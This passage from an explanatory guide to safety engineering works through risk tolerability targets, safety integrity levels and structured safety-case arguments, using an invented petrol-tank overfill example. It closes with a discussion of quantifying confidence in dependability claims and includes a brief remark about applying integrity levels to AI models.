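The last figure comes from a political judgement about the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the plants, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the danger was only just tolerable. HSE calls all these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Showing only that a risk is under the upper limit therefore adds very little to a safety case.

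Gross disproportion is now in dispute. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking only what is proportionate. Nail's law firm had proposed a nearly identical test to the taskforce. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and promised an expert panel, due to report by June, on how the industry should apply the three regions. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an analysis that found the clarification of risk definitions more than 90 days late by the end of September.

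*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a US proposal to drop "as low as reasonably achievable", the 50-year-old requirement to reduce radiation doses below the legal limits where possible. One radiation health physicist told Brumfiel that the standard was ambiguous and had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures.

### A target for the tank

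The regulator's figures cover either a whole site or all the dangers a person faces at work, so the engineers still need a target for a single event. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to get one.

The calculation starts from a limit of one 50-death accident in 5,000 years. Keeping frequency times deaths constant gives a limit of 0.0002 × 50 = 0.01 a year for a single death. The broadly acceptable line, following later HSE guidance, is 100 times lower, at 0.0001. The target for an existing site is the middle of this range, which is 0.001 on a scale of powers of ten, and the target for a new site is the lower line. Dividing each target by ten leaves room for about ten similar accidents on the site, so the final targets for one death are 0.0001 a year at an existing site and 0.00001 at a new one.

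All the figures for the tank from here on are invented. Suppose a fire would kill five people. The depot already exists, so its target is 0.0001 ÷ 5 = 0.00002 fatal fires a year, or one every 50,000 years. The engineers also check the risk to each individual. If 20 people share the danger equally, each person's risk of death is 0.00002 × 5 ÷ 20 = 0.000005 a year, or 1 in 200,000. That is well below the upper limit for workers, although it includes only the risk from this hazard.

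Dividing by ten is a convention, and Stanley and colleagues admit that it often will not fit. A depot with 40 such scenarios, each exactly meeting its target, would use four times the allowance for the whole site.

Next the engineers estimate the risk without the shut-off. The gauge fails 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. They assume that every failure leads to an overfill and that 5% of overfills cause a fatal fire.

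- Fatal fires without the shut-off: 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year
- Reduction needed: 0.01 ÷ 0.00002 = 500
- Largest allowed chance that the shut-off fails when needed: 1 ÷ 500 = 0.002

This is a simple form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which each independent safeguard reduces the frequency of the accident by a set factor. The alarm does not count as an independent safeguard because it shares the gauge. If the team had wrongly counted it as one that works nine times in ten, the reduction needed from the shut-off would have fallen from a factor of 500 to a factor of 50.

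The calculation leaves out the fault tree's other route to an overflow, in which the operator is not watching and the sounder has failed. The team must either show that this combination is rare or include it. If it added 0.05 demands a year on the shut-off, the reduction factor needed would rise to 625.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers usually express such a requirement as a safety integrity level, or SIL. The international standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511, define four levels. For a function that is rarely needed, such as the shut-off, each level covers a tenfold range of the average probability of failure on demand.

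| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The tank's figure of 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 band. Mistakenly crediting the alarm would have raised it to 0.02, which is only SIL 1. An identical tank at a new depot would have a target ten times stricter, so it would need SIL 3.

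The engineers can now write the safety requirement for entry TANK-01 in full:

> When petrol in the tank reaches the high-level set point during filling, the independent shut-off must close the inlet valve and stop the flow before petrol reaches the rim. It must do so at the highest flow the pipeline can deliver and in any weather in which the depot fills the tank. It must not depend on the gauge, display, alarm or operator's response. The valve must then stay closed until the pump has stopped and an operator has reset the shut-off. The average probability that the shut-off fails on demand, counting the switch, wiring and valve together, must be no more than 0.002 (SIL 2).

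Only the last sentence comes from the calculation. The flow rate comes from the HAZOP, the weather from the failed winter tests, and the rule about reopening from STPA. Without those conditions, the depot could install a very reliable switch too high to stop a fast delivery in time.

The number also depends on how often the shut-off is tested, because a dead switch can go unnoticed. Suppose the shut-off develops a hidden fault 0.004 times a year and the depot tests it once a year. A fault then lasts six months on average, so the chance of finding the shut-off dead when petrol arrives is 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002. Testing every two years would raise this to 0.004, which is still within SIL 2 but twice the tank's limit. The engineers therefore require a test of the whole function every year.

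A risk that meets the target may still not be ALARP. At the target, the expected loss is 0.00002 × 5 = 0.0001 deaths a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, a second shut-off that removed nine-tenths of the remaining risk would be worth about £150 a year, or £3,000 over 20 years, ignoring discounting and damage to property. If it cost £100,000, or 33 times its benefit, the depot could reasonably refuse it. A £10,000 device would cost about three times its benefit, which is close enough to the inspectors' rule of thumb that people could disagree about whether the depot should fit it.

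### Integrity levels in cars

Car makers use a different scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ISO 26262 defines. They rate a malfunction in a particular driving situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E1 (situations drivers very rarely meet) to E4 (common situations). Controllability runs from C1, where nearly everyone involved could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not.

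Adding the three numbers gives the same answer as the standard's table. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. A total below 7 needs only ordinary quality management. Hard braking without warning on a motorway might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D. If nearly all drivers could cope with the fault, it would be rated C1 instead and the level would drop to B.

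Exposure here describes the driving situation. The part's failure rate does not affect the rating, whereas the tank's SIL followed directly from the gauge's failure rate. An engineer therefore cannot interpret a level from one standard as if it came from the other. The ASIL table is a risk matrix with a third axis, so its broad categories can cause the same problems.

### Doubts about integrity levels

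Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel between SILs and the safety levels that AI companies set for their models, and would like comparable industry standards for AI. They also acknowledge "long-standing reservations" about SILs.

One of the main doubts is whether a probability of failure suits software, which does not wear out the way a switch corrodes or a valve starts to stick. Software fails because it contains mistakes, and the same mistake causes a failure every time the triggering conditions occur. The standards therefore call for more rigorous development at higher levels, but critics object that nobody has shown that the methods for SIL 3 make software fail ten times less often than those for SIL 2. Showing that any system meets such a low failure rate is a separate problem.

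Engineers can also misread a SIL. A shut-off that fails on 0.009 of demands is within SIL 2, but it would allow 0.00009 fatal fires a year, more than four times the tank's target. Suppliers advertise individual switches as "SIL 3 capable", but the level applies to the whole function, which can still fail if the valve jams. Reliability also doesn't help if the requirement is wrong, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander's software.

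A safety integrity level (SIL) can also be wrong because the target behind it is wrong. Stanley and colleagues, safety consultants, report that similar plants use targets that are sometimes orders of magnitude apart, and so require different protection for no clear reason. They have seen analyses that specified SIL 3 for minor events because of errors in the method and the target, and others in which several errors happened to cancel out. They draw on their own consulting experience and give no count of these cases, but a reviewer who sees "SIL 2" in a safety case has good reason to ask for the calculation.

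### Extreme severity and unknown probability

The tank calculation works because engineers can estimate how often gauges fail and how many people a fire would reach. For some hazards, they can estimate neither likelihood nor severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if deploying an AI model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so all such hazards would rank equally at the top, and a safeguard that halved the probability would not change the result.

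A finite severity does not help much in ranking a hazard if the probability is unknown. An accident that would kill a million people, with an annual probability somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, has an expected toll of between 0.1 and 1,000 deaths a year. Whether it ranks above a hazard that reliably kills ten people a year depends on which end of the range the analyst chooses.

Feakins and colleagues propose ALARP as a solution, since it lets a risk owner stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This only partly helps, because the test still weighs cost against risk. No cost is disproportionate to an infinite risk, and the ratio can't be calculated if the risk is unknown. Good practice would normally fill this gap, but a new technology may have none. Two questions from HSE's withdrawn guidance remain useful. The guidance asked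 operators what more they could do to reduce a risk and why they had not done it, and people can answer the first question without knowing a probability.

HSE's 2001 document has a fuller procedure for such cases. It calls for precaution when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and when the uncertainty is too great for ordinary assessment. Good reason means evidence or a plausible causal explanation, such as a close similarity to something already known to be dangerous. Without this condition, a hazard could be ranked first just because someone described it in a frightening way.

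When the likelihood of an event is more uncertain, assessors give more weight to its consequences, and in the extreme they assume it will happen. They then design controls against credible scenarios, from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one. For example, they treat a suspected carcinogen as if it causes cancer and control it strictly. If no control seems trustworthy, HSE considers a ban, like the 1967 ban on the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen.

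Assessors still have to judge which scenarios are credible, and the procedure does not rank one catastrophe against another, but it does produce requirements. If nobody knew how often the tank's gauge failed, the engineers could assume it would fail and require two shut-offs of different types, each able to stop the flow alone. They could check that both were present and worked, but they could not say how often the tank would still overflow.

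## Turning a hazard log into an argument

Entry TANK-01 in the hazard log now has a target, a safety requirement and test records. A reader who wants to know whether the tank is safe still has to work out how these fit together. Engineers usually explain the connection by making one claim for each hazard in the log. They call this a hazard-directed breakdown, and most of the more elaborate argument patterns extend it.

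### One claim per hazard

Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Patterns* (1998) that engineers were already reusing safety arguments by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. The copied text still contained assumptions from the earlier project, and a faulty argument could spread without anyone tracking where it had been used. Kelly and McDermid proposed recording good arguments as patterns, with blanks to fill in and notes on where each pattern does and does not apply. The Safety Critical Systems Club now keeps a catalogue of about two dozen patterns.

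In a hazard-directed breakdown, the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The hazard log and the acceptance criteria provide its context. The log lists the hazards, and the criteria define "acceptably". Each hazard has its own supporting claim, which states that engineers have eliminated the hazard or reduced its risk to the target. The criteria make these claims testable by replacing vague wording such as "the overflow risk is sufficiently low" with a specific limit like "overflows cause at most 0.00002 fatal fires a year".

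The top claim covers the whole system, but the lower claims cover only the hazards in the log. If engineers have controlled every hazard in the log, it follows that they have controlled every hazard in the system only if the log includes them all. So the argument needs a further claim that the log is adequate. Without it, a depot with an empty hazard log could truthfully say that it had controlled every identified hazard, and deleting a difficult entry would make the safety case easier to complete.

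Many safety cases include this step only as an assumption, like the oval marked A in the control-system diagram, so nobody has to support it. If the writers make it a claim instead, they have to say which methods the team used, who took part, and how the results compare with incident records. No team can prove that its list is complete, but a reviewer can use this evidence to judge how thoroughly the team searched. The evidence may be poor. The two workshops at the warfarin clinic, for example, could hardly have supported such a claim, because they probably missed many risks.

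Even with an adequate list of hazards, the argument also has to cover their interactions and combined risk. Kelly and McDermid describe a similar pattern that splits the top claim into claims that each function of the system is safe. They add a claim that the functions are independent or that any interactions between them are harmless. An argument over hazards needs a similar claim, because controlling one hazard can worsen another. For example, when the shut-off closes the tank's inlet valve, it prevents an overflow but raises the pressure in the pipeline. The risks also add up across the site, even if each hazard meets its own target.

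Kelly and McDermid also give a pattern for ALARP, which sorts the hazards by risk before arguing about them. If the log contains no intolerable risks, the log is the evidence for that. Otherwise, the writers must show that engineers have eliminated each intolerable hazard or reduced its risk. A risk reduced only to "tolerable" needs three more claims: the hazard is necessary for some benefit, engineers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and reducing it further would be disproportionately expensive. One pitfall is leaving a gap between the three risk bands, because a hazard that falls in the gap gets no argument.

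### Generating the argument from tables

A hazard log is a table, and the argument breaks down every row in much the same way, so software can draw much of the diagram. In *A Lightweight Methodology for Safety Case Assembly* (2012), Denney and Pai give rules for turning tables of hazards and requirements into GSN. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, where the engineers developing the Swift, an experimental electric unmanned aircraft, already maintained such tables. Denney and Pai wanted to spare them from maintaining a separate safety case by hand.

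The hazard table lists each hazard with its causes, mitigations and safety requirements. Two further tables hold system requirements and lower-level "functional" requirements. They list each requirement's source, what it has been allocated to, how engineers will verify it, and where the results are. In simplified form, the rules are:

```
For each group of hazards:
    create the goal "[group] is mitigated"
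    add the strategy "Argument over identified hazards"
    attach the assumption that the list is complete

    For each hazard in the group:
        create the goal "[hazard] is mitigated"
        if the table lists causes:
            add the strategy "Argument over identified causes"
            attach the assumption that the causes are complete
            for each cause:
                create the goal "[cause] is managed"
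                add the strategy "Argument by [mitigation]"
        else if it lists mitigations:
            add the strategy "Argument by [mitigation]" for each
        else if it lists only a safety requirement:
            add "Argument by satisfaction of safety requirement"
        else:
            treat the entry as the heading of a new group
        create the goal "[safety requirement] holds"
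            under the strategy it belongs to

For each requirement:
    find its goal, or create "[requirement] holds"
    attach its source as context
    add goals for any lower-level or allocated requirements
    if the table lists a verification method:
        add the strategy "Argument by [verification method]"
        add a blank goal, and attach the listed evidence
```

Denney and Pai tried the rules on a few rows from the Swift's tables. One group, propulsion hazards, contained two entries, the motor overheating and someone programming the motor controller incorrectly. The rules turned these into an argument of about 30 elements. In the branch for overheating, one cause is insufficient airflow and the mitigation is monitoring. The resulting requirement is that the autopilot system can monitor the temperature of the engine and motor controller, and the evidence is a pre-flight checklist.

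This branch is complete enough to show two weaknesses. Monitoring the temperature does not cool the motor, and the branch doesn't state what the aircraft or its pilot does when the reading is too high. It is also unclear how a checklist filled in on the ground shows that the monitoring will work in the air. The rules put a blank goal between the checklist and the requirement, and an engineer has to write the claim that connects them. That claim is the hardest part of the branch, and the tables don't contain the information software would need to write it.

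The assumption about completeness appears automatically, in the words "completely and correctly identified to the extent possible". The last four words make it almost impossible to refute, since a team that misses a hazard can always say it did what was possible. Denney and Pai mark the generated goals and strategies as undeveloped, so that nobody mistakes the output for a finished case. However, the rules treat a hazard with no cause, mitigation or requirement as the heading of a new group, so an entry that somebody forgot to fill in looks the same as a heading.

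Changes to the argument can also lead to changes in the tables. In the Swift example, Denney and Pai added two more ways to deal with a wrongly programmed controller: a check of the settings before flight and another while the software runs. The method adds these to the hazard table as mitigations and to the requirements table as requirements. This is useful because people often notice a missing control only when they try to write the argument.

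The test shows that the conversion is feasible, but it doesn't measure how much time engineers saved or whether reviewers found more mistakes. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, which also covers the Swift, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) wrote the system-level argument by hand and generated the lower levels from mathematical proofs about the flight software. *Automating the Assembly of Aviation Safety Cases* describes joining a handwritten part and a generated part automatically.

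Software can also use design models to fill in an argument pattern. In *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues link each blank in a pattern to the type of model that can fill it, such as a description of the software's architecture or the results of an FMEA. The program finds every matching item and creates a claim for each. If no machine-readable model exists, the blank stays in the argument for a person to fill.

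### Putting the causes into the argument

A single claim per hazard can hide much of the reasoning. Gleirscher and Carlan complain that safety arguments tend to stay too abstract, with one evidence symbol standing for a large package of fault trees. Such a diagram would show a reviewer of the tank that a fault tree exists, but not that a stuck gauge disables both the display and the alarm. Several argument patterns add the causes between the hazard and the evidence.

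Denney and Pai's *Safety Case Patterns* (2015) turned their earlier rules into two general patterns. The first, the extended hazard-directed breakdown, goes from a hazard to its component hazards, then to causes, mitigations and safety requirements. The step from hazard to component hazards can be repeated for each level in the log. The second pattern goes from each safety requirement to a verification method and its results. The argument follows the log column by column, so it is easy to trace, but it contains only what the log has columns for. For example, if the log has a single field for "causes", the argument won't show which causes must occur together.

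Gleirscher and Carlan keep the logic of the original analysis in a pattern with three modules. The top module divides the hazards into dangerous single failures, which come from FMEA, and dangerous events at system level, which come from fault trees or STPA. The middle module has a version for each method. For each important minimal cut set, the fault tree version has a claim that engineers have eliminated that combination of events or made it rare enough. The FMEA version has a claim for each high-ranking failure mode, and the STPA version has one for each unsafe control action and the hazard it leads to. In the bottom module, the writers show for each countermeasure that they derived the right requirement, changed the design to meet it, and verified the change.

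In the train door example, one dangerous event is the train departing with its doors open, and one cut set for that event is a faulty position sensor together with faulty infrared sensors. The countermeasure is to use more robust sensors. The FMEA part of the argument covers a controller that miscalculates the door's position. This part relies on the same robust sensors, a fault detector and a wiring check.

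For the tank, splitting the argument by cut set would give one claim about a stuck gauge with a failed shut-off, and another about an inattentive operator with a dead sounder and a failed shut-off. The shut-off appears in both, so a reviewer should check it most closely. But Gleirscher and Carlan leave common-cause failures out of the pattern for simplicity. If an analyst has wrongly entered the gauge in the fault tree as two unrelated events, the resulting argument will be well organized but contain the same mistake. Gleirscher and Carlan tested an early version on 18 master's students, and four of the six groups could apply it directly to their own analyses. This suggests that trained people can fill in the pattern, but not that their arguments are any better.

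Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, build the whole argument from STPA. They also use a train door, and one branch runs as follows:

- **Hazard:** the door closes on a person in the doorway.
- **Unsafe control action:** the controller does not command the door to open when someone is in the way.
- **Causal factors:** the controller's model of the situation omits this case, or the sensor fails to detect the person.
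- **Requirements:** the controller must issue the "open" command when the door is partly open and someone is in the doorway. The sensor must have less than a 0.01 chance of failing in a year, and the system must monitor that it is working.

The branch ends at an undeveloped claim that engineers have implemented and verified the requirement, because STPA does not cover that work. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani state an assumption for most of the steps, which makes the argument easy to examine. One assumption is that identifying and elaborating the causal factors mitigates the unsafe control action. Taken literally, this is false, because identifying a cause, such as a broken sensor, does not fix it. Another is that verifying the requirements addresses all the causal factors. This assumption needs its own support, because they also write that analysts commonly miss scenarios, causal factors and requirements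 at this stage of STPA.

Mylius sets out a similar route in the CAE notation, in eight steps:

1. Claim that the system is safe to deploy in a stated context.
2. Argue that this is true if none of the listed losses occurs.
3. Make a claim for each loss that the system prevents it.
4. Argue that preventing the hazards behind a loss prevents the loss.
5. Make a claim for each hazard that particular control actions prevent it.
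6. Argue over the ways in which each control action could be unsafe.
7. Argue over the loss scenarios that could lead to each unsafe control action.
8. Provide evidence that mitigations are in place or that the system meets its safety requirements.

At the depot, one path would run from deaths to petrol above the safe level, then to the operator's "stop" command, to a failure to give that command, and finally to a gauge that sticks low. If the depot later replaces the gauge, the engineers can find that scenario and follow the path upwards to every claim they need to review. This traceability is the main benefit. Mylius also suggests that the method can build confidence that the safety case has missed no causal factor, but that seems too strong, because the structure only holds the scenarios that analysts have found. The claims in the structure also state that a loss or hazard is "prevented",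 which leaves no obvious place for residual risk, so a writer with a numerical target would have to add the numbers.

These patterns work well together. The depot could use the plain breakdown for most of its log. It could split the argument about the overflow by cut set, because the numbers matter there, and add a branch from STPA for operators who fill until the alarm sounds.

### The tank's argument

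Suppose the depot has now fitted the replacement switch and added two entries to its log: TANK-02, delivery of the wrong fuel, and TANK-03, excess pressure in the pipeline when the inlet valve closes. The evidence and the new figures below are invented.

- Claim 1: The tank is acceptably safe to fill with petrol from the pipeline.
  - Context: the hazard log, the target for each entry, the depot's present layout and the highest pumping rate.
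  - Argument: this is true if the log is adequate, every entry meets its target, and the risks are acceptable together.
  - Claim 2: The log includes every credible hazardous event during filling.
    - Evidence: records of the HAZOP, FMEA, fault tree and STPA; a comparison with ten years of incidents at similar depots; an outside engineer's review.
  - Claim 3: Overflows (TANK-01) cause at most 0.00002 fatal fires a year, and the risk is ALARP.
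    - Argument: multiply how often petrol reaches the shut-off by the chance that the shut-off fails and the chance that an overflow causes a fatal fire. 0.25 × 0.0015 × 0.05 is about 0.000019.
    - Claim 3.1: Petrol reaches the shut-off at most 0.25 times a year.
      - Evidence: maintenance records for the gauge (0.2 a year); sounder tests and alarm logs, which put the combination of an inattentive operator and a dead sounder at 0.05 a year.
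    - Claim 3.2: The shut-off fails on at most 0.0015 of these occasions.
      - Evidence: failure data for the switch, wiring and valve together (0.003 hidden faults a year); records showing that the depot tests the whole function every year.
    - Claim 3.3: When it works, the shut-off stops the flow before petrol reaches the rim, and the valve stays closed until an operator resets it.
      - Evidence: timed tests at the highest flow; tests of the new switch in freezing conditions; reset tests.
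    - Claim 3.4: No credible single cause disables both the gauge and the shut-off.
      - Evidence: drawings of the wiring and power supplies; an analysis of shared causes, including cold, lightning and maintenance errors.
    - Claim 3.5: At most 5% of overflows cause a fatal fire.
      - Evidence: a study of how vapour would spread; a survey of ignition sources and of where people work.
    - Claim 3.6: Reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth.
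      - Evidence: a quotation of £100,000 for a second shut-off, against a benefit of about £3,000.
  - Claim 4: Deliveries of the wrong fuel (TANK-02) meet their target.
    - Evidence: sampling records; an audit of the pipeline company's batch controls.
  - Claim 5: Pressure in the pipeline (TANK-03) stays within the pipe's limit.
    - Evidence: a calculation for the pump running against a closed valve; the pipe's pressure-test certificate.
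  - Claim 6: The risks are acceptable together, and no control makes another hazard unacceptable.
    - Evidence: the total for all hazards on the site; a check that Claim 5 covers a sudden closure by the shut-off.

Writing the argument leads to a change in the log. The safety requirement still has the limit of 0.002, which covered only the stuck gauge. Claim 3.1 also covers the inattentive operator, so the engineers need to tighten the limit to 0.0016. The new shut-off, at 0.0015, only just meets the new limit.

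The alarm logs under Claim 3.1 have to show that operators normally stop the pump before the alarm sounds. If operators go back to filling until it sounds, a failed sounder alone will let petrol rise to the shut-off, and the figure of 0.05 will be too low. The STPA finding therefore affects the calculation, although the original scenario involved no fault and had no number attached.

Claim 2 is the hardest to support because it has no target to meet and its evidence only describes how people searched for hazards. A reviewer could accept all of Claim 3 and still reject Claim 1 because nobody considered, say, a lorry hitting the inlet pipe.

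### Faults in the link

If a writer simplified the diagram by deleting Claims 3.1 to 3.6 and attaching the shut-off's test records directly to Claim 3, readers would have to guess how the tests support a limit on fatal fires. All the evidence in the diagram would still be genuine, but the tests don't show how often petrol reaches the switch or whether an overflow would ignite. This seems to be the most common kind of gap in diagrams that otherwise look finished, and the blank goal in the Swift's argument is there to prevent it.

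A hazard may also have no claim. Suppose the engineers drew the argument in January, and a contractor adds TANK-04, a leaking drain valve, to the log in March. Claim 1 refers to "the hazard log" as context, so a reader would naturally think the argument covers the leak.

Claims without a hazard are harder to interpret. For example, an argument might claim that the tank is earthed against static electricity when no entry in the log mentions static. Static can ignite petrol vapour, so the right correction is to add the cause to the log, even though deleting the claim would also make the documents match. The Swift's tables include a real example, a requirement that critical systems be redundant, which came from a review board rather than the hazard table. Denney and Pai allow this in their method but note that full traceability would need a hazard as well. Without one, an engineer who later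 wants to remove the redundancy can't tell what it protects against.

The same requirement illustrates the danger of assuming that controls are independent. The Swift's engineers derived from it a requirement for dual redundancy in the flight control system, which they verified by visual inspection. An inspector can see that there are two units, but not whether a single software mistake would stop both. Denney and Pai give another example in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, where a claim about a battery system rests partly on having a spare. An oval beside the strategy contains the assumption that the spare fails independently of the main battery. Writing the assumption down is good practice, but the spare may add very little protection if both batteries come from the same faulty batch.

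The tank calculation under Claim 3 multiplies the frequency of gauge failures by the shut-off's usual chance of failure, which is correct only if the two failures are unrelated. Suppose that one gauge failure in 100 comes from something that also disables the shut-off, such as a power surge. These events alone would cause 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001 fatal fires a year, five times the target. The yearly test of the shut-off would not reveal the problem, because both devices would work normally until the surge.

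### What software can check

A program can easily find some of these faults by comparing the reference numbers in the log with those in the argument, then listing every hazard without a claim and every claim without a hazard. According to Denney and Pai, tools can also check that an argument contains no loops, that every claim leads to evidence, and that certain types of claim have at least two separate lines of support. These checks matter because safety cases become too large to inspect by eye. One partial argument for an unmanned aircraft had more than 500 elements. Their toolset, AdvoCATE, now also holds the hazard log and the hazard analyses, according to the slides *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024), so separate copies are less likely to become inconsistent.

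Generated arguments have a stronger guarantee. In their 2015 report, Denney and Pai sketch a proof that their algorithm always produces a correctly formed argument if the pattern is sound and the table is complete. Reviewers can then examine the pattern once, instead of the much longer finished argument, and use their remaining time to check the content. If the table is incomplete, the algorithm leaves out any part of the pattern that has no data, so a missing mitigation may produce a shorter branch with no visible gap. The approach of Hawkins and colleagues seems safer here because the unfilled blank stays visible.

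The proof covers only the form of the argument. If someone entered "repainting" as the mitigation for an overheating motor, the software would produce "Argument by repainting", and the branch could pass every structural check. An engineer has to judge whether a mitigation would work, whether the evidence applies to the conditions of use, whether the team searched widely enough for hazards, and whether the lines of support are independent. A tool that counts these lines would treat the tank's display and alarm as two, unless somebody had recorded that both depend on the same gauge.

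## How much confidence the argument can carry

Claim 3.2 of the tank's safety case is that the shut-off fails on at most 0.0015 of the occasions when petrol reaches it. Even if that figure is right, nobody knows on which delivery the shut-off will fail. The figure may also be wrong, perhaps because the failure data came from a different model of switch or because the analysts overlooked something that disables the shut-off. Specialists call uncertainty about what the equipment will do *aleatory*, and uncertainty about whether the analysis is right *epistemic*.

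The tank calculation covered only how often equipment fails, not the chance that the calculation itself is mistaken, and that chance is not small. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as regulators require are "so often wrong".

### Adding the doubt to the risk

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, combine the two uncertainties in one number. Suppose an engineer is 1 − x sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most p, and will not say anything more. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability p if the engineer is right, and fails every time if the engineer is wrong. The probability of failure to assume is then:

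(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

If the engineers are 99% sure that the shut-off meets its original limit of 0.002, then x is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.002 − 0.00002, or about 0.012. This is six times the limit and falls in SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. With the earlier figures for gauge failures and fires, there would be a fatal fire about every 8,300 years on average, when the target was one every 50,000.

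Most of the 0.012 comes from the doubt, so a better switch would hardly help. Even if the engineers claimed that the shut-off never fails, with 1% doubt they would still have to assume a failure probability of 0.01. To get the total down to 0.002, they would need, for example, 99.9% confidence in a failure probability of 0.001.

An unlisted hazard affects this calculation through x. Suppose floodwater can short-circuit the shut-off's wiring, and the hazard log does not mention floods. The value of p stays the same because it comes from failure data on known causes. Only the engineers' confidence can allow for the flood, and they have to set it by judging how thoroughly they searched for hazards. Given the results from the warfarin clinic, anyone who is 99% sure that a hazard log is complete should have strong reasons.

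The bound assumes that the system always fails if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that lets analysts choose a less extreme figure:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

P is the probability that the argument is right. Suppose overflow is the only hazard in the depot's log, at 0.00002 fatal fires a year. The engineers see a 5% chance that the log omits another hazard, which would add one fatal fire every 1,000 years, so P is 0.95. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.00002 + 0.05 × 0.00102 = 0.00007 fatal fires a year, three and a half times the figure the argument supports. This calculation is difficult because someone has to estimate the risk from a hazard that nobody has identified.

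Successful operation lowers the bound quickly, because one success rules out the possibility that the shut-off always fails. By the method of Bishop and colleagues, the tank's figure of 0.012 drops to about 0.0045 after one failure-free demand, 0.0024 after ten and 0.0021 after fifty. It can't drop below 0.002 unless the engineer makes a further claim, such as that the system may have no faults. That may be reasonable for simple, formally verified software, but not for a switch that corrodes. The tests also have to exercise whatever is in doubt, so fifty clean tests in dry weather are no evidence about the flood.

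Doubt about the evidence changed the risk assessment for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that went through licensing in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. A review of the plant's wider safety case then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware system. The regulators accepted the new figure, and representative testing after licensing supported it.

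Even so, Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the assessors had been or needed to be. Members of a later study group suggested pairing ALARP with "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted the idea by 2011. IEC 61508, the standard that defines SILs, gave no guidance on confidence either.

### How many clean tests it takes

Testing is the most direct way to gain confidence in a failure probability. If the shut-off failed on a proportion p of demands, the chance of n clean demands in a row would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To be confident to a level c that the true figure is better than p, the engineers need that chance to be no more than 1 − c. This gives the number of clean demands they need:

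n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For 0.002 at 99% confidence, n is −4.605 ÷ −0.002002, or 2,301 after rounding up.

| Failure probability to show | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.002 | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula assumes that the demands are independent and represent real use, that the testers notice every failure, and that the equipment does not change. The depot tests its shut-off once a year, so 2,301 tests would take 23 centuries. The engineers could fit them into a few weeks, but every test would then share the same weather and the same nearly new switch, and the hidden faults that develop over a year would have no time to appear. The evidence for Claim 3.2 is therefore failure data from many similar parts. Using these data avoids the need for thousands of tests on the depot's own shut-off,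 but the engineers have to show that the other parts and their working conditions were similar enough to the depot's.

If the number of tests is the only source of doubt, x + p − xp is much too pessimistic, since a shut-off that has met 2,301 demands without failing clearly does not fail every time. The bound is more useful when people doubt the assumptions, such as whether the tests were the right ones, because running more tests does not settle that.

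### Very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below the tank's. The best-known example is the requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, do not think this requirement unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. But they argue that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets the requirement.

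If an observer with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for T hours without failing, then by one analysis the chance that it survives another t hours is T ÷ (T + t). It therefore has even odds of running for as long again. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and would give only even odds, well short of 99% confidence.

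Finding and fixing faults during testing gives diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time needed to achieve a given average time between failures rose from 22 to 70 times that average. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

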